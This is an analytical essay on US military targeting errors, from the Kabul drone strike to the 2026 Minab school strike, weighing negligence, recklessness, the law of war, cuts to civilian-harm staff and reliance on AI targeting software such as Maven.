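The Kabul strike had a familiar cause, although Said was right that its circumstances were unusual. He treated it as an exception partly because it was an act of self-defence and not a normal counterterrorism strike. That reason counts against him, because Lewis's 2013 report had identified self-defence as a common setting for misidentification, since troops who expect an attack read hostile intent into innocent behaviour. The attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 was also a hasty strike in defence of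 troops on the ground, and most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen were hasty too.

The count of incidents is probably too low, because forces that mistake a civilian for a fighter will usually record a dead fighter. In Kabul, the team took an explosion, probably of a gas tank, as proof of a bomb. Luke Hartig, a former official who worked on drone policy, asks in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* whether other exploding gas tanks have led the military to think it had hit a bombmaker.

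Defenders of the military object that the incidents are a small share of all strikes. An introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), a legal commentary on a Duke University site, compares about 1,400 reported Iranian deaths with the more than 15,000 targets that US and Israeli forces had struck by late March. It calls the low toll a testament to those forces' efforts to avoid civilian casualties. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* made the same argument about Syria. Lewis doesn't give the total number of attacks, so his 2,000 incidents could be 10 percent of 20,000 attacks or 1 percent of 200,000.

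This objection would defeat a claim that American forces are generally careless, but it doesn't defeat Lewis's claim. An airline with one crash in a million flights is still negligent if it knows about a faulty valve and leaves it in place. Similarly, the thousand operators are right 99 percent of the time, but five of their ten errors are avoidable.

Counting all targets also understates the error rate for the most difficult decisions. Many targets in Iran were presumably runways, radars and missile sites, where nobody had to decide whether a man with a bag was a terrorist. A fairer rate would divide misidentifications by the number of strikes in which someone had to infer who a person was or what a building was for. The military could calculate this rate from its own files.

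### Remedies, hindsight and cost

Lewis's example of zooming out fits Kabul less well than he thought. He wrote that the family had apparently been out of view, but according to Said, the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Hartig adds that Said later told the New York Times that two children and four adults were in view with nine seconds to go. At least some of the children were on the screen, and the crew overlooked them. Zooming out might have revealed others, but it wouldn't have fixed the failure to notice those already in view.

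A second observer whose only job was to look for civilians would have been a better remedy. Said defended the crew by telling reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that "you have to be like, no kidding, looking for it". That is also a good reason to assign someone to look, and Hartig asks why the team had no trained person doing so after two decades of strikes that had killed children. CIA analysts reportedly saw children but couldn't warn the drone's operators in time. Said acknowledged that the strike team hadn't told others it was about to fire, and that telling them might have delayed the strike for a few minutes while someone checked the area again.

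The aid-office check fits the case better, and the team had eight hours to make it. A match would have suggested an ordinary reason for the bag, the passengers and the containers, though it wouldn't have proved Ahmadi innocent, since a bomber could also visit an aid office. Hartig says the team had no idea what the building was. Either the military had no record of the office after 20 years in Kabul, or the record never reached the people who needed it. The crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital six years earlier made a similar error by not properly using a no-strike list that included the hospital.

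Hindsight still makes remedies look easier than they were. The Pentagon must have received hundreds of recommendations about civilian harm, and after Kabul it was simple to pick out the two or three that might have saved the family. The Department of Defense similarly warns in its summary of Said's review that what is clear now was less clear in real time. That is a good defence of the operators, who had hours or seconds, but it does little to excuse the department, which had known about the camera problem for about a decade and had received Lewis's warning about misidentification in 2013.

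A fair test would apply each recommendation in that 2013 report, which was written before the Kabul strike, to every later strike in a sample. Analysts could then count how many wrongful strikes each remedy would have prevented and how many justified ones it would have delayed or stopped. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Without one, Lewis's claim that workable remedies existed is well supported for Afghanistan, where forces had used some of them, and less certain elsewhere.

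Remedies can also have military drawbacks. An operator who zooms out loses detail shortly before firing, and a red team takes experienced people away from other work. Waiting can get people killed when the threat is real. If the Corolla had held a bomb, a delay might have let it reach the airport and the crowds around it. If the 30-second check in the imaginary force also let two real bombers escape each year, it would no longer be an obvious gain, even though it prevented five wrongful strikes.

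Killing civilians also sets back a military's own operations. Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) recounts that senior American commanders came to see civilian casualties as counterproductive. Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro defend a similar view in an essay on "courageous restraint" in *The Changing Rules of War* (2017), a journal issue on the law and ethics of war. Their title describes limiting civilian casualties as part of a winning strategy. This argument applies best to wars like the one in Afghanistan, where troops need local people's help, and less well to a short air campaign. An aid-office check takes so little effort that it is easy to justify in either kind of war, but requiring a second drone over every target would be much harder to justify.

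### Remedies adopted and abandoned

Lewis's 2021 claim that the Pentagon had failed to adopt remedies was mostly right when he made it, though it rests heavily on his own account of meetings and reviews he took part in. A Central Command spokesman told The New York Times for *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that the command investigated every credible incident and tried to learn from its mistakes. It may well have tried, but the newspaper's reporters found that officials hadn't looked for patterns across their own files.

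The following year, Austin's action plan met many of Lewis's demands and provided 166 posts, up from fewer than five. This made the accusation of negligence much weaker for a while.

The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Their opinion is informed, but some of them may have worked on the programme, and nobody has measured its effect. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. Turse found that the Pentagon has meanwhile developed an AI assistant to speed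 up the work of the remaining staff.

Dismantling the programme changed the accusation. Before 2022 the department had failed to act on lessons set out in the Joint Staff's 2013 report. By 2025 it had written many of them into its rules, hired people to apply them and heard its officers' advice to keep the programme. It could still argue that the programme cost too much or slowed operations, but it could no longer say that its leaders were unaware of the problem.

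### Whether an institution can be at fault

Lewis uses the word "negligence" in its everyday sense of not taking enough care. Said was asking whether particular people had been careless or had broken the law, so Lewis and Said can both be right. John Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary, went further than Said by also ruling out poor leadership, in remarks quoted by the military news site Coffee or Die. Lewis's evidence directly contradicts Kirby's claim about leadership.

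Devitt summarises a distinction by the political scientist Neta Crawford that helps describe the disagreement. Crawford separates genuine accidents from deaths that result from an organisation's procedures, training and rules, and from deaths that planners foresee and accept in order to achieve a military goal. In her view, militaries too often treat deaths caused by their procedures as accidents, or blame them on a few bad soldiers. Said described the Kabul strike as "an aggregate process breakdown", which fits Crawford's category of deaths caused by procedures, although he still called the strike an honest mistake.

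Some philosophers deny that an organisation can be morally to blame, because it can't feel guilt or shame. Devitt acknowledges this objection and simply assumes that military organisations can bear responsibility. A better answer is that the sort of fault Lewis has in mind doesn't require feelings of guilt. The Pentagon can receive reports, compare options, spend money and change its rules. If it has a duty to protect civilians, it can perform that duty well or badly, whatever its members feel. People already judge hospitals and airlines this way.

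Blaming an institution risks letting everyone in it avoid responsibility. Tracing the fault to particular decisions can prevent this. Someone disbanded Mullen's working group, someone assigned civilian harm to an official with no time for it, and someone declined to pay for the 2018 review. These people may have had good reasons, and none of them targeted anyone in Kabul. But they had years to think, while the drone crew had hours, so it is reasonable to expect more of them than of the crew.

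### Honest mistake, negligence, recklessness and accepted risk

Negligence and recklessness are different degrees of fault. Devitt defines an action as negligent if the person doesn't consider the probable harm, and as reckless if the person can foresee the harm but does nothing to prevent it. The warehouse that US forces suspected of holding rockets can illustrate the difference.

| Description | What the person knew or did | In the warehouse case |
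|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Took reasonable care and was still wrong | The analyst makes every normal check, but the flour crates look just like rocket crates |
| Negligence | Overlooked a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The analyst forgets to check the list of aid sites, which includes the warehouse |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead | The analyst knows that the list is years old and that aid groups store food nearby, but recommends the strike without checking |
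| Accepted risk | Expected some harm and judged the military gain to be worth it | The commander expects to kill three workers and approves the strike because the rockets threaten a town |

Accepting a risk to civilians can be lawful if the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military gain. The rules for a strike can also determine how much risk is accepted. Hartig notes that the Kabul team reportedly needed only "reasonable certainty" about its target and the absence of civilians, while many other strikes required "near certainty". Whoever chose the lower standard accepted a higher chance of error before the drone took off.

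By these definitions, the Kabul crew's mistake was either honest or negligent, depending on how carefully a reasonable crew would have looked for children. It wasn't reckless, because nobody on the crew realised that children were there. The department knew misidentification was a problem but didn't act on it before 2022, which looks like negligence. Ending the programme in 2025 was either an accepted risk or a reckless decision. Hegseth had made "lethality" a priority, so it matters whether the programme made US forces less effective, but the Pentagon hasn't published evidence that it did.

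### What the law of war requires

The main legal rule on care in attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The Netherlands is bound by the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never joined, though both accept that they must take feasible precautions.

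This standard protects people who had to decide quickly with poor information. But what is feasible for an analyst depends on what the institution did earlier. If nobody has put Kabul's aid offices into the targeting system, the analyst can't check them in time and hasn't broken the rule. A military could reduce its crews' legal duties by preparing them badly.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, which could support a wider duty to prepare and to learn from errors. States haven't clearly accepted such a duty. *“Mistakes” in War*, a 2024 law review article by the Yale professor Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, examines what international law requires of states whose systems keep producing predictable mistakes. Lawyers also disagree about whether a military's voluntary policies can gradually become law. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies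 and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, by Voss, Thibodeau and colleagues, records a 2024 debate on this question. If such policies can become law, governments may become more reluctant to adopt good ones.

A state can violate the law of war without any of its soldiers committing a war crime. If its forces failed to take feasible precautions, the state is responsible, and calling the attack a mistake doesn't change that, as Lawfare argued after the Minab school strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated intelligence in that strike as such a failure.

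### Why negligence is rarely a war crime

Prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind to convict someone of a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, but not mere negligence, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, concludes that nobody is criminally liable under international law if no one acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having a guilty mind.

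The International Criminal Court holds military commanders to a stricter rule and can convict one who should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. But the rule applies only if the subordinates committed a crime, so it doesn't cover a commander whose crews keep making honest mistakes.

Hathaway and Khan challenge the common view that a mistake can't be a war crime. They argue from case law and thousands of pages of military records that recklessness can satisfy the requirement of criminal intent, and that some repeated "mistakes" may meet that standard. The argument is promising in cases where an officer knows that strikes based on a particular kind of evidence have often killed civilians, and still approves one on that evidence alone, with no extra check.

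The recklessness standard is much harder to apply to a whole campaign than to a single strike. Every commander knows that some strikes will go wrong. If knowing that were enough for recklessness, anyone who ordered a thousand strikes with a 1 percent error rate would be a criminal, however carefully the crews worked. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person knew of a more specific risk and had no good reason to take it. In a large military, the analyst who understands the pattern and the officer who approves the strike are usually different people.

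### Neglect of duty in US military law

American military law punishes carelessness that wouldn't amount to a war crime. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect duties they knew or should have known about. Neglect here means failing to take the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same situation. Ordinary carelessness that causes an unlawful death can also amount to negligent homicide under the code.

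Said found no dereliction in the Kabul strike. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* objects that nobody can evaluate this finding while the legal analysis is secret. It notes that Said also told reporters there were opportunities to make the assessment "more carefully, given time", and that the operators weren't really looking for children. These remarks show that the question was closer than the phrase "honest mistake" suggests, but they don't prove dereliction. A prosecutor would have to establish what duty each person had and how much time there was to perform it.

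In the Kunduz case, the military disciplined 16 people administratively but charged nobody with a crime. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), the killing was reckless or negligent but not intentional. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of criminal charges inexplicable and argued that negligence doesn't necessarily excuse a person under the American military code.

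Article 92 applies only to individuals, which limits its use against the failures that concern Lewis. If no one on the strike team was assigned to watch for civilians or check for aid offices, no one on the team neglected that duty. The lack of leadership and staff, which Lewis counts as a sign of negligence, therefore makes it harder to convict anyone of negligence. A prosecutor would have to find a more senior official who had a clear duty to set up those checks and didn't.

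Lawyers soon had to apply the same standards to the Minab strike. *Minab Revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, summarises Joseph Orenstein's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). According to the post, the strike clearly violated the law of war and negligence wouldn't make it a war crime, but someone may still have broken American military law.

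## The inquiry into the Minab school strike

Whether anyone broke American military law at Minab depends largely on who knew what before the missiles were launched. In March 2026 the Pentagon assigned its inquiry into this to a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them ever since. By 26 November the Pentagon had released nothing, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

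Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. In July, officials told CNN that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. In September, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg about outdated data and images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in an openly partisan newsletter. Its headline overstates the findings, since AI was only one of several causes the officials named. The officials may also have an interest in shifting blame. Someone at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, has reason to blame commanders for ignoring warnings, while someone at Central Command has reason to blame the data.

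### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's naval base, and American targeting records still listed it as part of the base on the day of the strike. Just Security describes the error as outdated "target coding" by the Defense Intelligence Agency, a term that apparently refers to the label for a site's use.

An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the LA Times, the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Pentagon is late in replacing that old database, MIDB, with a system called MARS. The correction was therefore available in one part of American intelligence for at least six years but never reached targeting staff.

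It isn't clear how specific the analyst was. The Decoder's headline refers to a note saying that the site was a school. In a July letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote only that the analyst had raised concerns about the accuracy of the old assessment. If the note identified a school, the building should have come off the list at once. Even a note about new walls and gates should have made someone look again.

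Kaine writes that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Those reviews are some of the most troubling evidence in the case, because some of them presumably took place in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry. If the reviewers relied on the same database, they were only checking the old label against itself.

Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound would have been a deliberate target, taken from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would also have looked at it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility has no obvious reason to object, so several people could approve the target without independently checking it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that two Israeli officials told the Washington Post the Americans hadn't cross-checked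 this target with Israel's military.

The explanation about old satellite images is consistent with two different failures. Erfan notes that playground markings were already visible in 2018. If Central Command's staff had no image showing them, their pictures must have been about eight years old, while the 2015 rules set a limit of 180 days for images used to estimate civilian harm. If they had a newer image, somebody overlooked what was in it. The officials' accounts don't show which failure occurred.

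In March, investigators didn't yet know how the old data had reached Central Command or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The reports about the 2019 note partly answer the second question.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error, but none of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to their teams. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, the department cut these staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. NPR had reported a cut of similar size in March, and the figure fits the 2022 plan's 166 posts, a tenth of which is about 17.

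A rough calculation shows how much difference the cut could have made. Suppose someone spends half an hour checking recent images of each of 1,000 targets:

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours

Ten people working 12-hour days could finish in a little over four days, while one person would need about six weeks. Much of the list existed long before the war, so a full team could have started early, with buildings beside homes and streets.

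The cuts removed a good chance of finding the mistake, but the old team might have missed it too. The programme was well staffed from about 2023 until early 2025, and the school stayed on the target list throughout that period. The specialists may not have reached the Iranian targets, or may have had no authority to reopen them.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the cuts more weight. Crootof argues that Minab was the kind of mistake the earlier programme was designed to prevent, and that how well the department designed its targeting process matters more than whether the process included AI. Her article appeared in April, before the reports about the 2019 note and the ignored warnings, both of which support her main point about the process.

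### Maven's part in the strike

Project Maven began in 2017, too late to have created the wrong label. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) concludes from the satellite record that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago.

In the Iran campaign, staff used the Maven Smart System to plan attacks as well as view intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If the compound had been on a list for years, Claude can't have discovered it. The software may have helped rank or schedule the compound as a target, but no public evidence shows this.

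The charge of over-reliance on AI is mainly about how targets were checked. Staff used to spend hours building and vetting lists of proposed targets. With Maven they did it in minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing about Minab. Relying on the software in this way would be a form of automation bias, in which people treat the lack of a warning as proof that a person or the software has checked the intelligence.

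Semafor's sources described a different sequence, in which a human reviewer who noticed something odd would, under common practice, send the target for further examination with computer vision. If both accounts are accurate, neither check would have started, because reviewers were waiting for software to flag a problem and the software would examine the building closely only after a reviewer had flagged one.

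CNN's reporting makes the role of software harder to judge. According to The New Arab's summary, alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, but commanders ignored them. Maven reportedly gave Central Command staff no such help.

The New Arab doesn't identify the platform. It may have been separate from Maven, and the target may have passed into Maven without its warning. Whoever connected the two systems would then share the blame. Another possibility is that the warnings reached senior commanders but not the staff using Maven. If Maven itself displayed the warnings, "over-reliance on AI" would describe the failure poorly, because people would have been overruling the software.

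In March, officials had said human error was a more likely cause than AI. The later finding of over-reliance doesn't necessarily contradict them. Expecting a program to perform a check it doesn't perform is also a human error, as is failing to tell staff what the program can do.

### Palantir's response

Erfan quotes Palantir as telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. The public record contains no proof that it did, and a software supplier can reasonably leave identifying Iranian buildings to intelligence agencies.

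Palantir had claimed credit for the speed of the campaign. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* that planning had taken "a fraction of the time" needed in earlier conflicts of this scale. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he expected people to remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. If the software removed hours in which people used to find mistakes, its designers and buyers should have considered other ways to find them.

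After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan thinks this amounts to fixing the gap that the investigators found. It isn't an admission of fault, and American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Courts can accept it as evidence that the repair was feasible, if the company disputes that. Palantir built the new functions within about seven months of the strike, which is good evidence that they were feasible.

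Nobody has published test results for the new check, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. It would have caught the error at Minab only if it had access to something besides the old entry, such as the analyst's note, a recent image or the school's website. A program that searched only the target database might have found no inconsistency.

Palantir also had little commercial reason to add the check without being asked. Crootof points out that the government shields military contractors from liability for defective products. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The Pentagon decided what to buy and how to use it, so it bears more responsibility than Palantir for the missing check.

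### How speed affects the number of mistakes

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody outside the military knows how many entries on the list were wrong or how many errors reviewers caught, but an invented example can show what happens when they have less time. The number of wrong targets that get through is:

wrong targets left = targets × error rate × (1 − share caught)

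Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, which makes 20. Careful reviewers catch 90 percent of them, and hurried reviewers catch half:

careful: 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 2

hurried: 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.50) = 10

The list is equally accurate in both cases, but a rushed review leaves five times as many wrong targets on it. Staff who work faster usually also review more targets. The same staff would leave one wrong target if they reviewed 500 carefully, but ten if they rushed through 1,000.

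Misplaced trust in software can have the same effect as haste. Suppose the careful reviewers hear that a new program will catch stale entries. They relax and find only half the errors, but the program has no such function. Ten wrong targets get through, when two would have done so if nobody had mentioned the program. If the program really did catch 80 percent of the errors that the relaxed reviewers missed, two would get through, no fewer than before. To get a real benefit from the program, the reviewers have to stay careful:

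1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.4

The formula also uses the same detection rate for every kind of error. Reviewers who catch most typing mistakes may catch almost no outdated labels, however slowly they work, if their only reference is the same outdated database. This seems to have been the situation at Minab for years. More review time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to look at new evidence.

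Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have so little time to check targets that "mistakes will be made". He also warned that design flaws can have outsized effects when machines do so much of the combining of intelligence. Lewis is similarly concerned about software that merely copies existing military tasks. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from unchallenged assumptions, and such software would repeat those assumptions faster.

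### The decision to ignore the warnings

According to three sources in a CNN report quoted by Common Dreams, senior officers put Iranian targets on the strike list despite receiving messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". In a later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen writes that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, because commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources said that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

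The commanders may have had a difficult choice between checking old data and keeping the advantage of surprise. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and an attacker who loses surprise may face missiles that could have been destroyed on the ground. Warnings about old data may also have been very common. If half of 1,000 targets had one and each took two hours to resolve, the work would take 1,000 hours, or more than four days for twenty people on 12-hour shifts.

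That would be a good reason to begin the war with targets that were both urgent and well verified, but a weaker reason to strike every old entry on the first day. People and weapons could have left the buildings at Minab, but the buildings themselves would still have been there. Commanders could have attacked radars and missile launchers first and left doubtful buildings until someone had looked at a recent picture.

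Even a short delay would probably have saved most of the pupils. Iranian state media announced at 10:15 that morning that schools across the country were closing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Parents were still collecting children when the missiles hit. The attackers couldn't have counted on the closure when they planned the strike, but on the second day the school would almost certainly have been empty.

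The old database entry, the hurried decision and the reliance on Maven probably all contributed to the strike. The database error is the best established, and without it the school would not have been listed as a military building. Haste can't fully explain the mistake, because unhurried reviewers had made it too. But the reported warnings gave commanders a last chance to catch the error, and they chose not to take the time. The role of AI is the least certain, though it seems to have helped the military move faster than it could check, and some staff may have checked less because they trusted the AI.

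### Which failures were known and preventable

Lewis's test for hidden negligence is whether an institution knew of a dangerous weakness, had a workable remedy and didn't use it. Here is how the reported failures compare.

| Failure | Who knew before the strike | Possible remedy | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 finding never reached the target database | The analyst knew of the change; the systems' managers presumably knew they weren't linked | Link them, or require analysts to send corrections by hand | Defense Intelligence Agency and Pentagon leaders |
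| Reviewers kept revalidating the school | Nobody is known to have noticed | Require a recent image and a second source at each review | Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command |
| Old entries went onto the strike list | Senior commanders, if CNN's sources are right | Check the entries again, or postpone doubtful buildings | Central Command |
| Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left | Hegseth, whose senior officers had advised him to keep the programme | Keep the team | Hegseth |
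| Maven didn't flag the stale entry | Unclear, since some staff thought it would | The check that Palantir added later | The Pentagon and Palantir |

The ignored warnings and the staff cuts don't fit the word "hidden" very well, because particular people made those decisions after hearing advice or warnings. An investigator could therefore judge each decision separately.

The gap between the two intelligence systems is a better example of what Lewis means. Each reviewer could reasonably trust the official record, and the analyst had written the finding down. The fault was in the connection between the two systems, which no single person on the strike team controlled. The gap lasted through parts of three presidential terms, so Hegseth can't be solely to blame for it. The Pentagon was already trying to replace the old database, which suggests its leaders knew it was inadequate.

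American forces had made similar mistakes before, with the no-strike list at Kunduz and the aid office in Kabul. At Minab, someone in the government had noticed that the site had changed. In at least two of these cases, the United States already had information that could have prevented the attack, but it didn't reach the people making the decision or they didn't use it. Three cases can't show how often this happens, but long before the war with Iran, the department had reason to examine how corrections reach targeting staff.

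One missed note may prove little if the Defense Intelligence Agency corrects thousands of entries a year, but only internal records could show whether it does. Cohen reports broader gaps in the targeting database, so Minab may not have been the only outdated entry. Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August how analysts report concerns about a target and how the military reviews it afterwards. A count of such concerns still unresolved in systems that targeting staff don't use would also help.

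### What officials knew and what they withheld

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said the cause, "obviously old info," was just as clear within days.

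In early March, President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran for the strike. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that he based this on unverified intelligence, so he may have believed it. It isn't clear whether anyone had told him about the military's assessment. On 11 March officials told reporters about the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, but the government didn't announce it.

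Trump's later statements were closer to the evidence but still inconsistent. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in Crust News, a small partisan outlet. In July he accepted that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but told Fox News he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report". He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

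The damage assessment normally has a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that the Pentagon still hadn't ordered this stage by early July, which sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. An American official replied that the general's investigation was meant to replace it, and that the investigator needed to be independent of any agency involved in the strike. That is a reasonable argument against letting the Defense Intelligence Agency judge an error in its own data. But one source suggested that the agency could have analysed the images while the general decided who was at fault, and the official's argument doesn't explain why it couldn't.

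The same source thought Pentagon leaders were trying to limit the damage. A year earlier, the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that the sites were "obliterated", and the agency's director later lost his job. This makes the suspicion plausible, but it is one unnamed person's reading of the leaders' motives.

Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. This may have done more harm than withholding the report from the public, because American forces were still attacking Iran. If the interviews showed that commanders were approving stale entries, other targeting teams needed to know immediately. Central Command could have issued an interim warning to recheck old entries without naming anyone under investigation.

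The official reasons for the delay became less convincing over time. In May, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, an official told CNN that the April findings had required more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That could justify some extra months. But in October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. If so, the timing was at least partly political.

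Congress tried several ways to get the report. In June senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). About two dozen Democratic senators later asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and how the department would prevent a repeat. In September the Republican congressman Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school. After news of a further delay in October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand again called for publication (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). More than three weeks after the election, the Pentagon still hadn't released the report.

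### The UN mission's finding

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions in September 2026. According to Crust News, which links to TIME's coverage, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It considered the school "clearly identifiable" and described the outdated database entry as a failure that "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as lacking credibility.

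"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The wording on negligence matters because recklessness, unlike carelessness, may be a war crime.

*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failure at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the people choosing the target hadn't at least accepted the risk. That goes further than the public evidence supports. The school was obvious in any good recent image, but that doesn't prove that the people who approved the strike had looked at one. Reviewers who kept approving the building as a target may have believed the label.

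The ignored warnings are better evidence of recklessness. An officer who knows that target files are years old and need checking, but approves them anyway to save time, accepts a risk that some of the buildings are now civilian. To prove a crime, a prosecutor would still need to show that a particular officer saw such a warning, that it covered the Minab entry, and that the officer understood the danger to civilians. The investigators' interviews and the platform's logs could provide much of this evidence, but Central Command controls both.

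## Proposals for records, disclosure and independent investigation

Central Command holds the logs and interviews from the Minab inquiry, so the command under investigation decides who sees the evidence. In the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student who died in al-Qaim in 2024, it isn't clear that the military kept any record of whether AI helped choose the target. Reformers want armed forces to document how they choose each target, let outsiders investigate, and tell legislatures more. These proposals depend on one another, because independent investigators need detailed records to work from, and those records do little good if only the command reads them.

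### What a strike record would hold

Ling (2024), who worked in the US Air Force's drone surveillance programme, asks in *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* whether reliance on AI could make war crimes impossible to investigate. Human Rights Watch wants all military AI to be traceable, meaning that investigators could follow an output back to its source. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviewed recent American bills and found that they give little guidance on what information the military must keep.

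For the imaginary warehouse, a strike record detailed enough to settle the questions left open in Kabul, al-Qaim and Minab might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the warehouse | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Strike number | One number on the target file, video and flight log | Nobody can match a death to a file |
| Software | Name and version of each model | The same faulty model supported other strikes |
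| Inputs | Satellite image from 3 May; building label from 2014, last checked in 2016 | Stale data |
| Output | "Truck", confidence 0.81; full text of any AI summary | A wrong detection or an invented detail |
| Acceptance | The analyst's code, the time, and 45 seconds with the image open | Approval without a real check |
| Checks | No-strike list searched; aid offices not searched | A missing step |
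| Objections | A second analyst asked for another day of filming; the commander refused and gave a reason | An ignored warning |
| Later review | A relative's report, the finding and any change in practice | A lesson that nobody applied |

A confidence of 0.81 is the model's own score, not an 81 percent chance that the label is right, and it can be far too high on unfamiliar terrain. Investigators still need the score, because they can gather 1,000 detections that scored about 0.8 and count how many were correct. If only 500 were, the score misled staff who relied on it.

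Review time is also an imperfect measure, because a log can show that an image was open for 45 seconds but not that anyone looked at it. But a typical time of five seconds across thousands of targets would be strong evidence that nobody was checking them.

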